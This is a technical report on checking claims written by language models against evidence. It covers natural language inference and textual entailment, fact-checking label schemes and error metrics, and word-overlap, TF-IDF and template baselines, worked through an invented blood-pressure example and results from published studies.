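# Entailment Classifiers and Learned Relation Models for Checking Generated Claims Against Evidence

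## The relations between a claim and its evidence

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, very likely true (entailment), very likely false (contradiction), or neither (neutral). Researchers built the task as a general test of language understanding, but it can also be used to check statements written by a language model. When the model offers a passage as evidence for a statement, a classifier trained for NLI can take the passage as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis, and judge whether the passage supports the statement. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes this arrangement for scientific claims, using a ready-made classifier with no further training.

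This report uses an invented example from here on. The evidence is one sentence: "In the trial the drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60, but it had no effect in younger adults." Four claims each relate to it in a different way.

- Claim A: "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60." The evidence supports it.
- Claim B: "The drug lowered blood pressure in younger adults." The evidence conflicts with it.
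- Claim C: "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults." The evidence limits it, because it backs only the narrower claim about adults over 60.
- Claim D: "The drug prevented strokes." The evidence is silent on it.

Support runs in one direction. The evidence supports Claim A, but Claim A does not support the evidence sentence, because the claim leaves out the younger adults.

### Why checkers take one claim at a time

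Language models tend to put several pieces of information in one sentence. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia. A sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. If a single verdict on the whole sentence requires support for every piece, a sentence with one error in five pieces scores the same as one that is wrong throughout. Adding a "partly supported" label requires annotators to agree on what counts as partly, and Min and colleagues thought that label too subjective to be reliable.

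They split the text into atomic facts instead, meaning short statements with one piece of information each. The score of a text $y$ is the share of its atomic facts $A_y$ that a knowledge source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

A text made up of Claims A and D would score one half. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 58%.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates three of its assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Claim C does not fit the first assumption well. The problem is how widely the claim applies, and splitting it further would not separate a good part from a bad one because it is already a single fact.

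Checking facts one at a time can also miss an error that exists only in their combination. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that blends a man from American football with a swimmer of the same name. The person in the paragraph never existed, but it gets a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact about one Hanley or the other.

### "Supported by this text" and "true"

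A checker establishes only how a claim relates to a given text, not whether the claim is true. Claim D may well be true, since some other trial may have counted strokes and found fewer, but the evidence sentence gives no reason to believe it. The evidence sentence does support Claim A, but that claim may still be false if the trial was badly run.

Min and colleagues chose this standard because sources disagree and users of a checker have to decide which source they trust. The literature on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents found by a search, follows the same convention. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a separate outcome, "ungrounded", for a claim that may be true but lacks support in the retrieved passages. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) uses only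 two labels and puts such a claim under "not supported".

People find it hard to set aside their own knowledge when judging whether evidence supports a claim. For *FEVER*, a large dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) told annotators to imagine that they had only the selected sentences and to ask whether those gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. One of their test cases paired the claim "Shakira is Canadian" with a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer. They wanted the label "not enough information", since the sentence does not rule out a second citizenship, although most people would call it a refutation.

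### Textual entailment

NLI classifiers learn to detect a relation with an older name, textual entailment. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* defines a text T as entailing a hypothesis H if a typical reader of T would conclude that H is very probably true. This definition depends on ordinary readers' judgment and on probability, unlike entailment in logic, where T entails H only if T cannot be true while H is false.

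*Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, gives counterexamples showing that neither textual nor logical entailment contains the other. A reader infers from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some passengers died. This does not follow logically, because "most survived" would still be true if everyone had. A reader also infers from "There are Algerians in Paris" that there are Algerians in France, but the inference depends on the fact that Paris is in France, which the text does not state. In the other direction, a self-contradictory text logically entails every sentence, and a few axioms entail theorems that no reader could infer just by reading them. These logical entailments do not count as textual entailments.

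Korman and colleagues also amend the standard definition so that T entails H if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what H expresses from what T expresses. This seems the better standard for checking claims, because readers do generalize results from older adults to all adults, and a checker that copied them would pass Claim C.

PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), from the first public competition on the task, discusses a borderline case that makes the definition more concrete. The text reports a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could in theory have been wounded then and died in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as true because a very probable inference was enough. Under the annotation guidelines, however, a hypothesis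 is false if any part of it goes beyond what the text allows one to infer, which is why Claim C fails.

Coverage is also a common source of disagreement between annotators. For the third competition, Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (*The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, 2007) discarded the 19.2% of test pairs on which their three annotators disagreed, usually because the hypothesis went further than the text. This made the test set cleaner but left it with fewer cases like Claim C than ordinary text would contain.

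### From the entailment challenges to FEVER

PASCAL, a European research network, ran the first Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge in 2005 with 17 submissions and only two labels, true and false. An optional pilot in 2007 asked systems to tell contradicted hypotheses from undecided ones, and *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues) made that three-way decision the main task in 2008. These collections held between one and two thousand pairs, too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which was large enough, with 570,152 pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Captions describe simple visible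 scenes and hardly ever involve time, belief or obligation, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) added MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. FEVER followed in 2018 with 185,445 claims, which annotators had made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. It kept the three-way decision but also required systems to find the evidence before judging the claim. Pipelines of this kind typically use an NLI model for the last step (Chausson and Ross, 2026, *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*), and the ready-made classifier in the 2026 study of scientific claims had been trained on MultiNLI and a version of FEVER.

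### What the label sets leave out

Most fact-checking datasets use the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Many deployed checkers need only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported". The four claims fall into these schemes as follows.

| Claim | Relation | NLI label | Fact-checking label | Binary label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adults over 60 | supports | entailment | supported | supported |
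| B: younger adults | conflicts | contradiction | refuted | unsupported |
| C: adults | limits | neutral (usually) | not enough information (usually) | unsupported |
| D: strokes | silent | neutral | not enough information | unsupported |

The three NLI labels do not distinguish Claim C from Claim D. The difference would matter to an editor, who could fix C by adding two words ("over 60") but would have to find another source for D or delete it. The label for C is also unstable, because someone who reads "adults" as "all adults" can fairly call the pair a contradiction. The binary scheme also gives B the same label as C and D, so it does not distinguish a statement that the evidence rules out from one that it never mentions.

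Merging labels also changes how hard the test is. SNLI's three labels are nearly equally common, so after Bowman and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral, a program could score 66% by always choosing the merged label.

The labels "neutral" and "not enough information" are not quite equivalent. "Neutral" describes the relation between one premise and one hypothesis, while "not enough information" in FEVER means that nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim, because the claim is too general or too specific. These claims have no evidence sentences attached, so Thorne and colleagues had to pair each one with a sentence from a similar page or a random sentence to train their classifier. The problem is worse in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that every "not enough information" example in SciFact has an empty evidence field,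 so a model can get that label right just by detecting the empty field.

Contradiction also depends on an unstated assumption that the two sentences refer to the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, and neutral otherwise. Similarly, Claim B conflicts with the evidence only if both concern the same drug in the same trial.

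Even the definition of "supports" varies between projects. Suppose a model combines Claims A and D: "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60 and prevented strokes." Under the RTE guidelines, this is a non-entailment. Under the prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for scoring the factuality of long texts, it is "not enough evidence", because part of it cannot be verified. Under the prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how language models handle conflicting evidence, it is SUPPORTS, because a document that backs any part of a claim is enough. Readers therefore need to check both definitions before comparing figures for "supported" claims from two such projects.

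Some datasets add a label. AVeriTeC, which collects real claims from fact-checking organisations, has a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence". In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a claim receives this verdict when one accepted quotation supports it, another contradicts it and nothing in the evidence resolves the conflict. The verdict applies to sources that disagree with one another, not to evidence that conflicts with a claim or to evidence that limits one. A procedure that works quotation by quotation could still give Claim C this verdict, because it would count the first half of the evidence sentence for the claim and the second half against it, even though the sentence is consistent.

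### Three ways to count errors

Take an invented test of 100 claims, 80 supported and 20 unsupported.

| | Checker passes the claim | Checker rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80 supported claims | 72 | 8 |
| 20 unsupported claims | 6 | 14 |

The checker is right 86 times, an accuracy of 86%. That number flatters it, because a program that passed everything would get 80%.

**Balanced accuracy** gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. It is the mean of the share of supported claims accepted (72/80, or 90%) and the share of unsupported claims rejected (14/20, or 70%), which here is 80%. The program that accepts every claim drops to 50%.

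**Macro-F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims given the label that were labeled correctly) and recall (the share of claims that should get the label that do get it). For "supported", precision is 72/78, recall is 72/80 and F1 is 0.91. For "unsupported", precision is 14/22, recall is 14/20 and F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.79. The measure extends easily to three or four labels, and a low F1 score on a rare label lowers the average as much as a low score on a common one.

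The **false-verification rate** is the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepted, here 6 of 20, or 30%. Do Rosario and Atef argue for reporting it separately because the two kinds of error have different consequences. Rejecting a supported claim leads to a retry or an unneeded hedge, while accepting an unsupported one presents an invention as verified. Balanced accuracy can hide which kind of error a checker makes more often. A second checker that accepted only 56 of the 80 supported claims and 2 of the 20 unsupported ones would also have a balanced accuracy of 80%, but its false-verification rate would be 10%.

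Do Rosario and Atef found a real case of this. On 495 claims, 198 of them unsupported, a small commercial checker and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached balanced accuracies of 73.3% and 73.8%, but the small checker passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims while GPT-6 Astra passed 14.1%. The balanced accuracies are averages over eleven datasets. If all the claims are pooled instead, the same answers give the small checker a balanced accuracy of 79.3%.

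### What a baseline is for

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In the 2008 entailment challenge, half of the pairs were entailments, so a program that always answered "entailment" would have scored 50% on the three-way task. The average submission scored 50.65%. A year earlier, one team reached 61% using little more than measures of how similar the two strings of words were, while most systems, including some that used elaborate grammatical and logical analysis, scored between 59% and 66%.

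The natural learned baseline for claim checking today is an off-the-shelf NLI classifier, run on the same claims and evidence as the system under test. A more elaborate checker may rewrite claims, search for more passages or consult several models. If it cannot beat the plain classifier, those extra steps add computation without improving the results.

The choice of baseline can decide what an experiment appears to prove. Pavlíček and colleagues gave several procedures the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. One language model, asked once, was right on 186. Letting a "Tribunal" overrule that model raised the count to 195. In the Tribunal, two model roles propose quotations for and against the claim, a third audits them, and ordinary code derives the verdict. Asking the original model five times and taking the majority answer cost about the same as the Tribunal and was right on 196, so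 the Tribunal's gain may not come from dividing the work among roles.

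## Word overlap and cue words

The simplest checkers use no trained model. They count the words that the claim and evidence share, look for a few cue words and numbers, and pick a relation by fixed rules. Running them takes very little compute, so they make a natural first baseline.

### A checker built from word lists

A basic version takes four steps.

1. **Normalise the words.** Put everything in lower case, drop words like "the" and "in", and reduce the rest to a dictionary form, so that "lowered" becomes "lower" and "younger" becomes "young".
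2. **Measure the overlap.** Take the share of the claim's distinct words $c$ that also occur among the evidence words $e$:

$$\text{overlap}(c, e) = \frac{|c \cap e|}{|c|}$$

3. **Look for cues.** These are negations ("no", "not"), hedges ("may", "suggests"), contrast words ("but", "however") and numbers in the claim that the evidence lacks.
4. **Apply thresholds.** If the overlap is below 0.5, answer "silent". Otherwise a missing number, or a negation on one side only, means "conflicts". Failing that, a hedge or contrast word that only the evidence contains means "limits". Anything left over is "supports".

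The blood-pressure sentence gives these results, with "no" and "but" counted as cues and not as ordinary words.

| Claim | Correct relation | Claim words found | "No" only in evidence | "But" only in evidence | Missing number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adults over 60 | supports | 7 of 7 | yes | yes | no | conflicts |
| B: younger adults | conflicts | 6 of 6 | yes | yes | no | conflicts |
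| C: adults | limits | 5 of 5 | yes | yes | no | conflicts |
| D: strokes | silent | 1 of 3 | yes | yes | no | silent |

The checker gets two of the four right, and changing the rules doesn't help. Removing the negation rule changes the verdict on A, B and C to "limits", and removing the contrast rule as well changes it to "supports". The three rows are identical in every column the rules use, so any rule based only on those columns has to give all three claims the same verdict.

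A different overlap formula divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two texts. It gives 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, but only because the claims differ in length. "The drug had no effect in younger adults", which the evidence fully supports, would score 0.4, below the claim that the evidence contradicts.

Splitting the evidence at "but" and comparing each claim with the closer half still scores two out of four. Claim A is now marked as supported, but so are Claims B and C. Claim B passes because it shares five of its six words with the first half, which contains no negation.

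Contradicted claims normally have high word overlap with their evidence, because a sentence has to be about the same thing as the claim to refute it. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) introduced a dataset of claims paired with closely similar evidence and measured the overlap in two-word sequences between claims and their evidence. It was only slightly higher for supporting pairs than for refuting ones, both in the new dataset and in FEVER.

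### How far longer lists go

Paul, Sharp and Surdeanu (2018), in *A Mostly Unlexicalized Model For Recognizing Textual Entailment*, built a fuller checker of this type for FEVER. They measured overlap separately for nouns and verbs, added antonyms from a dictionary, listed hedges and 19 refuting words such as "hoax" and "deny", and used a grammatical parser to check whether a verb in one text was negated in the other. A linear classifier learned how much weight to give each cue. It was right 56.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when given the correct evidence sentences and only claims that were either supported or refuted.

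Much of the model's accuracy depended on word overlap. Accuracy fell to 50.9% when Paul and colleagues removed the word-overlap features, but only to 55.8% when they removed refuting words and negations. Some of the learned weights look more like accidents of the training data than facts about English. For example, "predict" in a claim counted towards refutation, while "prediction" in the evidence counted towards support.

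The classifier wrongly accepted the claim that Christopher Nolan wrote and directed the film *Vedam*, although the evidence names someone else, because none of its features linked the name to the role. It also accepted "Sean Penn is only ever a stage actor" when the evidence listed his films, because "only" was not on its word lists. It wrongly rejected the claim that the Gettysburg Address is a speech. Paul and colleagues attributed this error to argumentative cues such as "despite", which opened the evidence sentence without disputing anything in the claim.

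Kwon (2026) found in *FACTWASH* that whether longer word lists would fix this depends on the kind of cue. Kwon's tool compares a memory stored by an AI system with the conversation it came from, and flags the memory if it has lost a hedge, a negation or the source of a statement. On sentences that other researchers had annotated, the word list for negation reached an F1 score of 0.91. The list for hedges reached 0.76, with recall of 0.66, and the list for attribution ("officials said") reached 0.63, with recall of 0.49. English has a fairly small stock of explicit negations but unlimited ways to express doubt or credit a source. When Kwon added forty phrases to catch one set of difficult examples, recall on that set rose from 25% to 92%, but it was only 14% on a new set of similar examples written afterwards.

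Even negation includes more than "no" and "not". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) uses a list of 214 cues, of which 167 are affixal, meaning the negation is part of a word, as in "unsafe". Kwon also points out that "lack" and "fail to" deny things without any explicit negation. In the blood-pressure example, though, the checker found "no" every time and failed because it had no way to tell that the word applied to the younger adults.

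### TF-IDF and logistic regression

Instead of choosing the cues by hand, one can give every word a number and let a classifier learn which ones matter. The usual number is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, the weight of word $w$ in text $d$ is

$$\text{tfidf}(w, d) = \text{tf}(w, d) \cdot \log \frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

where $\text{tf}(w, d)$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 medical passages, "drug" might occur in 500 and "stroke" in 10. A single occurrence would then get a weight of 0.7 for "drug" and 4.6 for "stroke", because sharing a rare word says more about whether two texts are on the same subject.

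Logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability for each relation. If $x$ is the list of all the features of a claim-evidence pair, the probability of relation $k$ is

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot x + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot x + b_j)}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_k$ and constants $b_k$ to make the labelled examples as probable as possible. Each word raises or lowers the score for each relation, and a person can read the weights afterwards.

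Many systems vary this recipe. *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge* (2017) describes an entry in a competition to decide whether a news article agrees with a headline, disagrees with it, merely discusses the same subject or is unrelated. Its input was the counts of 5,000 common words in the headline, the same counts for the article, and one number for how similar the two texts' TF-IDF weights were. A small neural network took the place of logistic regression. (*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) feeds a TF-IDF classifier the claim alone, to measure how far labels can be guessed without evidence.)

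The entry came third out of 50, but the competition's scoring favored the easy part of the task. Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018), in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, reran the top three systems and found F1 scores of about 0.99 for "unrelated" and at most 0.15 for "disagree". Only 2% of the pairs were labeled "disagree", which makes the label hard to learn, though human raters reached an F1 of 0.67 on it. The systems used shared words to classify two texts as related, and words like "said" to classify the article as only discussing the headline. Articles that disagreed with the headline seldom used an obvious word like "hoax".

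Counting words treats a text as a "bag of words", ignoring word order. This is the method's main weakness, and more training data can't remove it. Suppose the trial had found the opposite: "In the trial the drug lowered blood pressure in younger adults, but it had no effect in adults over 60." This sentence contains the same words as the original, each the same number of times, but it contradicts Claim A, which the original supports. A bag-of-words classifier gets identical input in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one, whatever weights it has learned. Counting pairs of neighbouring words barely helps, because the two sentences share 18 of their 19 pairs and differ only in whether "60" or "adults" comes before "but".

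*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a dataset for testing whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing when they share nearly all their words, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A bag-of-words model failed to learn the task even from PAWS training examples. BERT, a pretrained network that reads words in context, scored 33% on the pairs drawn from Quora questions when its training data lacked such examples, and 85% after Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 of them. A model that can use word order may therefore not do so until its training data require it.

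### The evidence-ledger study

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of these methods with a language model. The paper tests a tool for writers who draft with AI. For each claim, an agent based on a language model reads a packet of evidence, picks a relation and gives a short reason. If it picks anything but "supports", the claim goes back to the writer for review.

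The 2,335 test claims came from AVeriTeC (500), SciFact (300) and CLIMATE-FEVER (1,535), a set of real climate claims with evidence sentences. Chen and colleagues mapped the original labels onto four relations: "supports" (900 claims), "contradicts" (622), "missing evidence" (621) and "mixed evidence" (192). "Mixed evidence" covers evidence that backs one part of a claim and challenges another, as well as sources that disagree with one another, so it overlaps with "limits" but is not the same.

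The agent was compared with three baselines. One always answered "supports", one used word overlap and contradiction cues, and one used TF-IDF with logistic regression. The baselines had 3,877 labelled claims for tuning. The agent saw only the test claims and their evidence, without labels.

| Method | Relation accuracy | Macro-F1 | Claims needing review that it sent back (of 1,435) | Supported claims that it sent back (of 900) |
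|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "supports" | 0.385 | 0.139 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap and cues | 0.367 | 0.291 | 941 (65.6%) | 417 (46.3%) |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.383 | 0.303 | 1,038 (72.3%) | 547 (60.8%) |
| Language-model agent | 0.676 | 0.601 | 1,270 (88.5%) | 295 (32.8%) |

Neither word-based method was as accurate as always giving the same label. They compare better on macro-F1, because that baseline scores zero on three of the four labels.

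The review figures matter more to a writer. TF-IDF sent back 1,585 claims and the agent 1,565, so the author would have had almost the same amount of work with either. Of the claims sent back, 81% of the agent's needed review, compared with 65% of TF-IDF's. The TF-IDF figure is hardly better than picking claims at random, because 61% of the whole set needed review. The overlap rules reached 69%, but they let more bad claims through, with a false-verification rate of 34%, compared with 28% for TF-IDF and 11% for the agent.

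Chen and colleagues break the results down by relation only for the agent.

| Correct relation | F1 | Cases the agent found (recall) | Share of its answers that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts | 0.792 | 502 of 622 (80.7%) | 77.8% |
| Supports | 0.725 | 605 of 900 (67.2%) | 78.6% |
| Missing evidence | 0.599 | 428 of 621 (68.9%) | 53.0% |
| Mixed evidence | 0.289 | 44 of 192 (22.9%) | 38.9% |

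The agent was good at spotting contradictions but found fewer than one in four cases of mixed evidence. Its accuracy also varied by source, from 0.587 on the climate claims to 0.844 on AVeriTeC and 0.853 on SciFact. All three datasets are public, so the agent's underlying model may have seen them in training, even though the labels were removed from the test packets. That would have given it an advantage over the baselines.

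The agent was 29 points more accurate than TF-IDF, but that gap doesn't necessarily measure the value of using a language model. The study didn't test an entailment classifier, so we don't know how much of the gap a much smaller trained model would have closed.

An entailment classifier might have closed most of the gap in the evidence-ledger study or very little of it, depending on its training and on how the experimenters combined its scores. Results from other studies vary widely. On FEVER, with the correct evidence sentences supplied, Thorne and colleagues got 80.8% from a neural entailment model and 65.1% from a word-count model with the same design as the Fake News Challenge entry, both trained on FEVER. The same kind of entailment model scored 38.5% when trained only on SNLI's photo captions. The more recent off-the-shelf classifier in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI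 and Open-source LLMs* was right on 74% of SciFact claims but only 27% of claims from CliniFact, a set about clinical trials.

### A rule that compares numbers

A figure that appears in the claim but not in the evidence can be an unreliable sign of error, even though it seems like the safest cue. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, included a rule that rejects claims with such figures in their commercial checker, which otherwise relies on several models' answers. On 29,320 test claims, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones.

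That looks like a bad trade, with nearly four mistakes for every success. Balanced accuracy counts it differently. The test set has 22,832 supported claims and 6,488 unsupported ones, so the rule wrongly rejected 0.47% of the first group and caught 0.45% of the second. If all the claims are pooled, the effect on balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{29}{6488} - \frac{107}{22832}\right) \approx -0.0001$$

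or about a hundredth of a percentage point.

The benchmark's published score, however, averages balanced accuracy over eleven datasets of very different sizes rather than pooling their claims. One dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching a single one adds 0.08 points to the average. Another has 15,102 supported claims, and rejecting 107 of them would lower the average by only 0.03 points. A third has just 111 supported claims, so each wrong rejection there lowers it by 0.04 points. Hobbs and Hinson don't say which datasets the 136 decisions came from, and they acknowledge that the counts alone don't show whether the rule raised or lowered the final score. For a user who has to deal with each false alarm by hand, the 107 wrong rejections matter more than the average.

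A number can also match the evidence and still be wrong. "The drug lowered blood pressure in 60 adults" passes the rule because 60 occurs in the evidence, as an age. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that when a model filled in values from a conversation, between 51% and 57% of the values it made up also appeared somewhere in the conversation.

### Where cues are useful

Cue-based checks are cheap to run, and anyone can inspect them. When a rule rejects a claim because "1,243.56" is not in the invoice, a reviewer can confirm the reason in seconds and fix the rule if it is wrong. The price advantage has shrunk, since Kwon paid only about 16 cents to ask a small language model 400 one-sentence questions. But word lists also run offline and give the same answer every time.

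Fixed rules do best with exact values. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared how well a fixed-rule checker and a language model found wrong molecular formulas. The rules caught 92% of the errors and the language model caught 71%, but about half of the rules' alarms were false, compared with 14% of the model's. The rules also returned the correct formula, which a later step could use to replace the wrong one.

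String and number matching is less suited to ordinary prose. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes a design by the software company FlowX, tested it on 2,700 answers written by language models. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5. Matching scored 0.67 on texts written from structured records and about 0.57 on summaries and answers to questions. Across all the answers, matching scored 0.64, while two language models scored about 0.85. Averaging the matching score with either model's score did slightly worse than using the model alone.

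Cue words can still catch things that language models overlook. Kwon tested both on 44 memories that an AI system had actually stored, 20 of them misleading. The word lists flagged 19 of the 20, and about a quarter of all their flags were false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5, asked directly whether each memory would mislead a later reader, flagged 10. It tended to pass memories that kept the core fact but dropped the doubt attached to it. On examples with deliberately unusual wording, a smaller Claude model caught 92% and the lists 58%. The samples were small and Kwon labelled them alone, and on business emails only about a third of the lists' flags were correct. Even so, dropping a hedge is one way for a claim to go beyond its evidence, and a word list can at least identify the missing word.

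Word matching is also good at finding passages for a better model to judge. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* tested BM25, a relative of TF-IDF that also adjusts for text length, on scientific abstracts. BM25 put at least one correct evidence sentence in its top five for 92.8% of the claims, compared with 93.4% for a neural method that compares meanings. But the search only had to pick sentences from a single abstract already known to contain the evidence. When Thorne and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia with TF-IDF, the top five articles contained complete evidence for 55% of the claims that had evidence, and the five best sentences from those articles contained it for 44%.

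## Fixed patterns and template-made examples

Word lists fail on the blood-pressure example because they don't record which words belong together. A template restores some of that structure by fixing the sentence's form and leaving slots to fill. Templates have three quite different uses in claim checking. A checker can fit the claim and the evidence to the same pattern and compare what fills the slots. A rule can turn correct sentences into wrong ones for training or testing. And putting a label into a standard sentence can produce a hypothesis for an entailment classifier.

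### Matching slots

The usual pattern is a triple of subject, relation and object. *MQAG* (2023), a paper on checking summaries, gives the formula for a score that Goodrich and colleagues proposed in 2019. If $T_x$ is the set of triples that a program extracts from the source and $T_y$ the set it extracts from the summary, then

$$\text{Score} = \frac{|T_x \cap T_y|}{|T_y|}$$

Triples can distinguish reversed roles, such as "the bank sued the company" and "the company sued the bank", which a bag of words cannot. On the blood-pressure example, however, they do no better than counting shared words. The evidence and Claims A, B and C all contain (drug, lowered, blood pressure), so all three claims score 1, and only Claim D scores 0. The check can separate Claims A, B and C only if the pattern also has a slot for the population.

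| Claim | Triple | In the evidence? | Population | Same as in the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (drug, lowered, blood pressure) | yes | adults over 60 | yes |
| B | (drug, lowered, blood pressure) | yes | younger adults | no |
| C | (drug, lowered, blood pressure) | yes | adults | no |
| D | (drug, prevented, strokes) | no | none given | no |

With the extra slot, the checker passes A and rejects the rest, which is enough for a two-label scheme. It still can't distinguish B from C, because comparing two fillers is itself a small entailment problem. The checker would need the information that "adults over 60" falls inside "adults" and outside "younger adults". Without similar information, it would reject a correct claim about "people older than 60".

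Refuting Claim B with the second half of the evidence is harder still. The triple is (it, had, no effect), so a program has to work out that "it" means the drug and that "had no effect" contradicts "lowered". Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* that the method of Goodrich and colleagues could not handle negated relations or synonyms for a relation.

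Many extractors copy the relation from the sentence, so two sentences that state the same fact in different words can produce triples that don't match, as *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) points out. For example, the triples from "The drug lowered blood pressure" and "blood pressure fell on the drug" differ in all three slots. Goodrich and colleagues switched to an extractor that picks relations from a fixed list, but such a list is hard to complete. *Open Information Extraction on Scientific Text* (2018) counted 698 types of relation in the correct triples from only 400 sentences.

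Conditions vary as much as relations do, since a result may hold only for one dose, one season or one kind of patient. *CondRelBench* (Anuyah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a claim as $(E_1, R, E_2 \mid C)$, where $R$ is the relation that links $E_1$ to $E_2$ and $C$ is a single open slot for whatever restricts that relation. Its example is a finding that having two or more births lowered breast cancer risk only among women with a BRCA1 mutation. A plain triple omits the mutation and turns the finding into a claim about all women, which is the same mistake as Claim C.

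### Making errors by rule

Training a checker takes many wrong claims, and labelling them by hand is slow and expensive. Kryściński and colleagues generated such claims automatically for FactCC, a checker for news summaries. They took a random sentence from an article and applied a set of transformations to it. Suppose the sentence is "Maria Lopez said 40 of her patients were well," and the article also mentions Paul Chen and the number 12.

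| Transformation | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into another language and back | "According to Maria Lopez, 40 of her patients were well." | consistent |
| Swap an entity for another from the article | "Paul Chen said 40 of her patients were well." | inconsistent |
| Swap a number for another from the article | "Maria Lopez said 12 of her patients were well." | inconsistent |
| Swap a pronoun | "Maria Lopez said 40 of his patients were well." | inconsistent |
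| Add or remove a negation | "Maria Lopez said 40 of her patients were not well." | inconsistent |
| Repeat or delete random words | "Maria Lopez said said 40 of her patients were well." | unchanged |

This produced 1,003,355 training examples, about half of them inconsistent. On 503 summary sentences that Kryściński and colleagues had labelled by hand, a BERT model trained on these examples reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 51.5% when trained on MultiNLI and 52.1% when trained on FEVER. However, they had removed the neutral examples from both datasets, so the MultiNLI and FEVER models were not trained on claims that were unsupported but not contradicted.

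FactCC mostly missed what its developers called commonsense mistakes, which people spot easily but which are hard to write as rules. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured how much made-up errors differed from real ones. They trained several checkers either on examples made with FactCC's rules or on low-ranked outputs of a paraphrasing model, which are more likely to contain mistakes. The checkers were right more than 90% of the time on held-out news examples made in the same way, but they did worse on real summaries. The ranges below are balanced accuracies across the checkers.

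| Training examples | Tested on CNN/DailyMail summaries | Tested on XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | 56% at best | 66–79% |

XSum consists of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that reword the article heavily. Goyal and Durrett sorted the errors of a summarizer trained on XSum and found that 60% introduced information that wasn't in the article. FactCC's swaps never do this, because they take the replacement from the article. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay closer to the article, and their errors come mostly from condensing several sentences into one. One summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there. Few of FactCC's rules besides the pronoun swap produce errors of this type.

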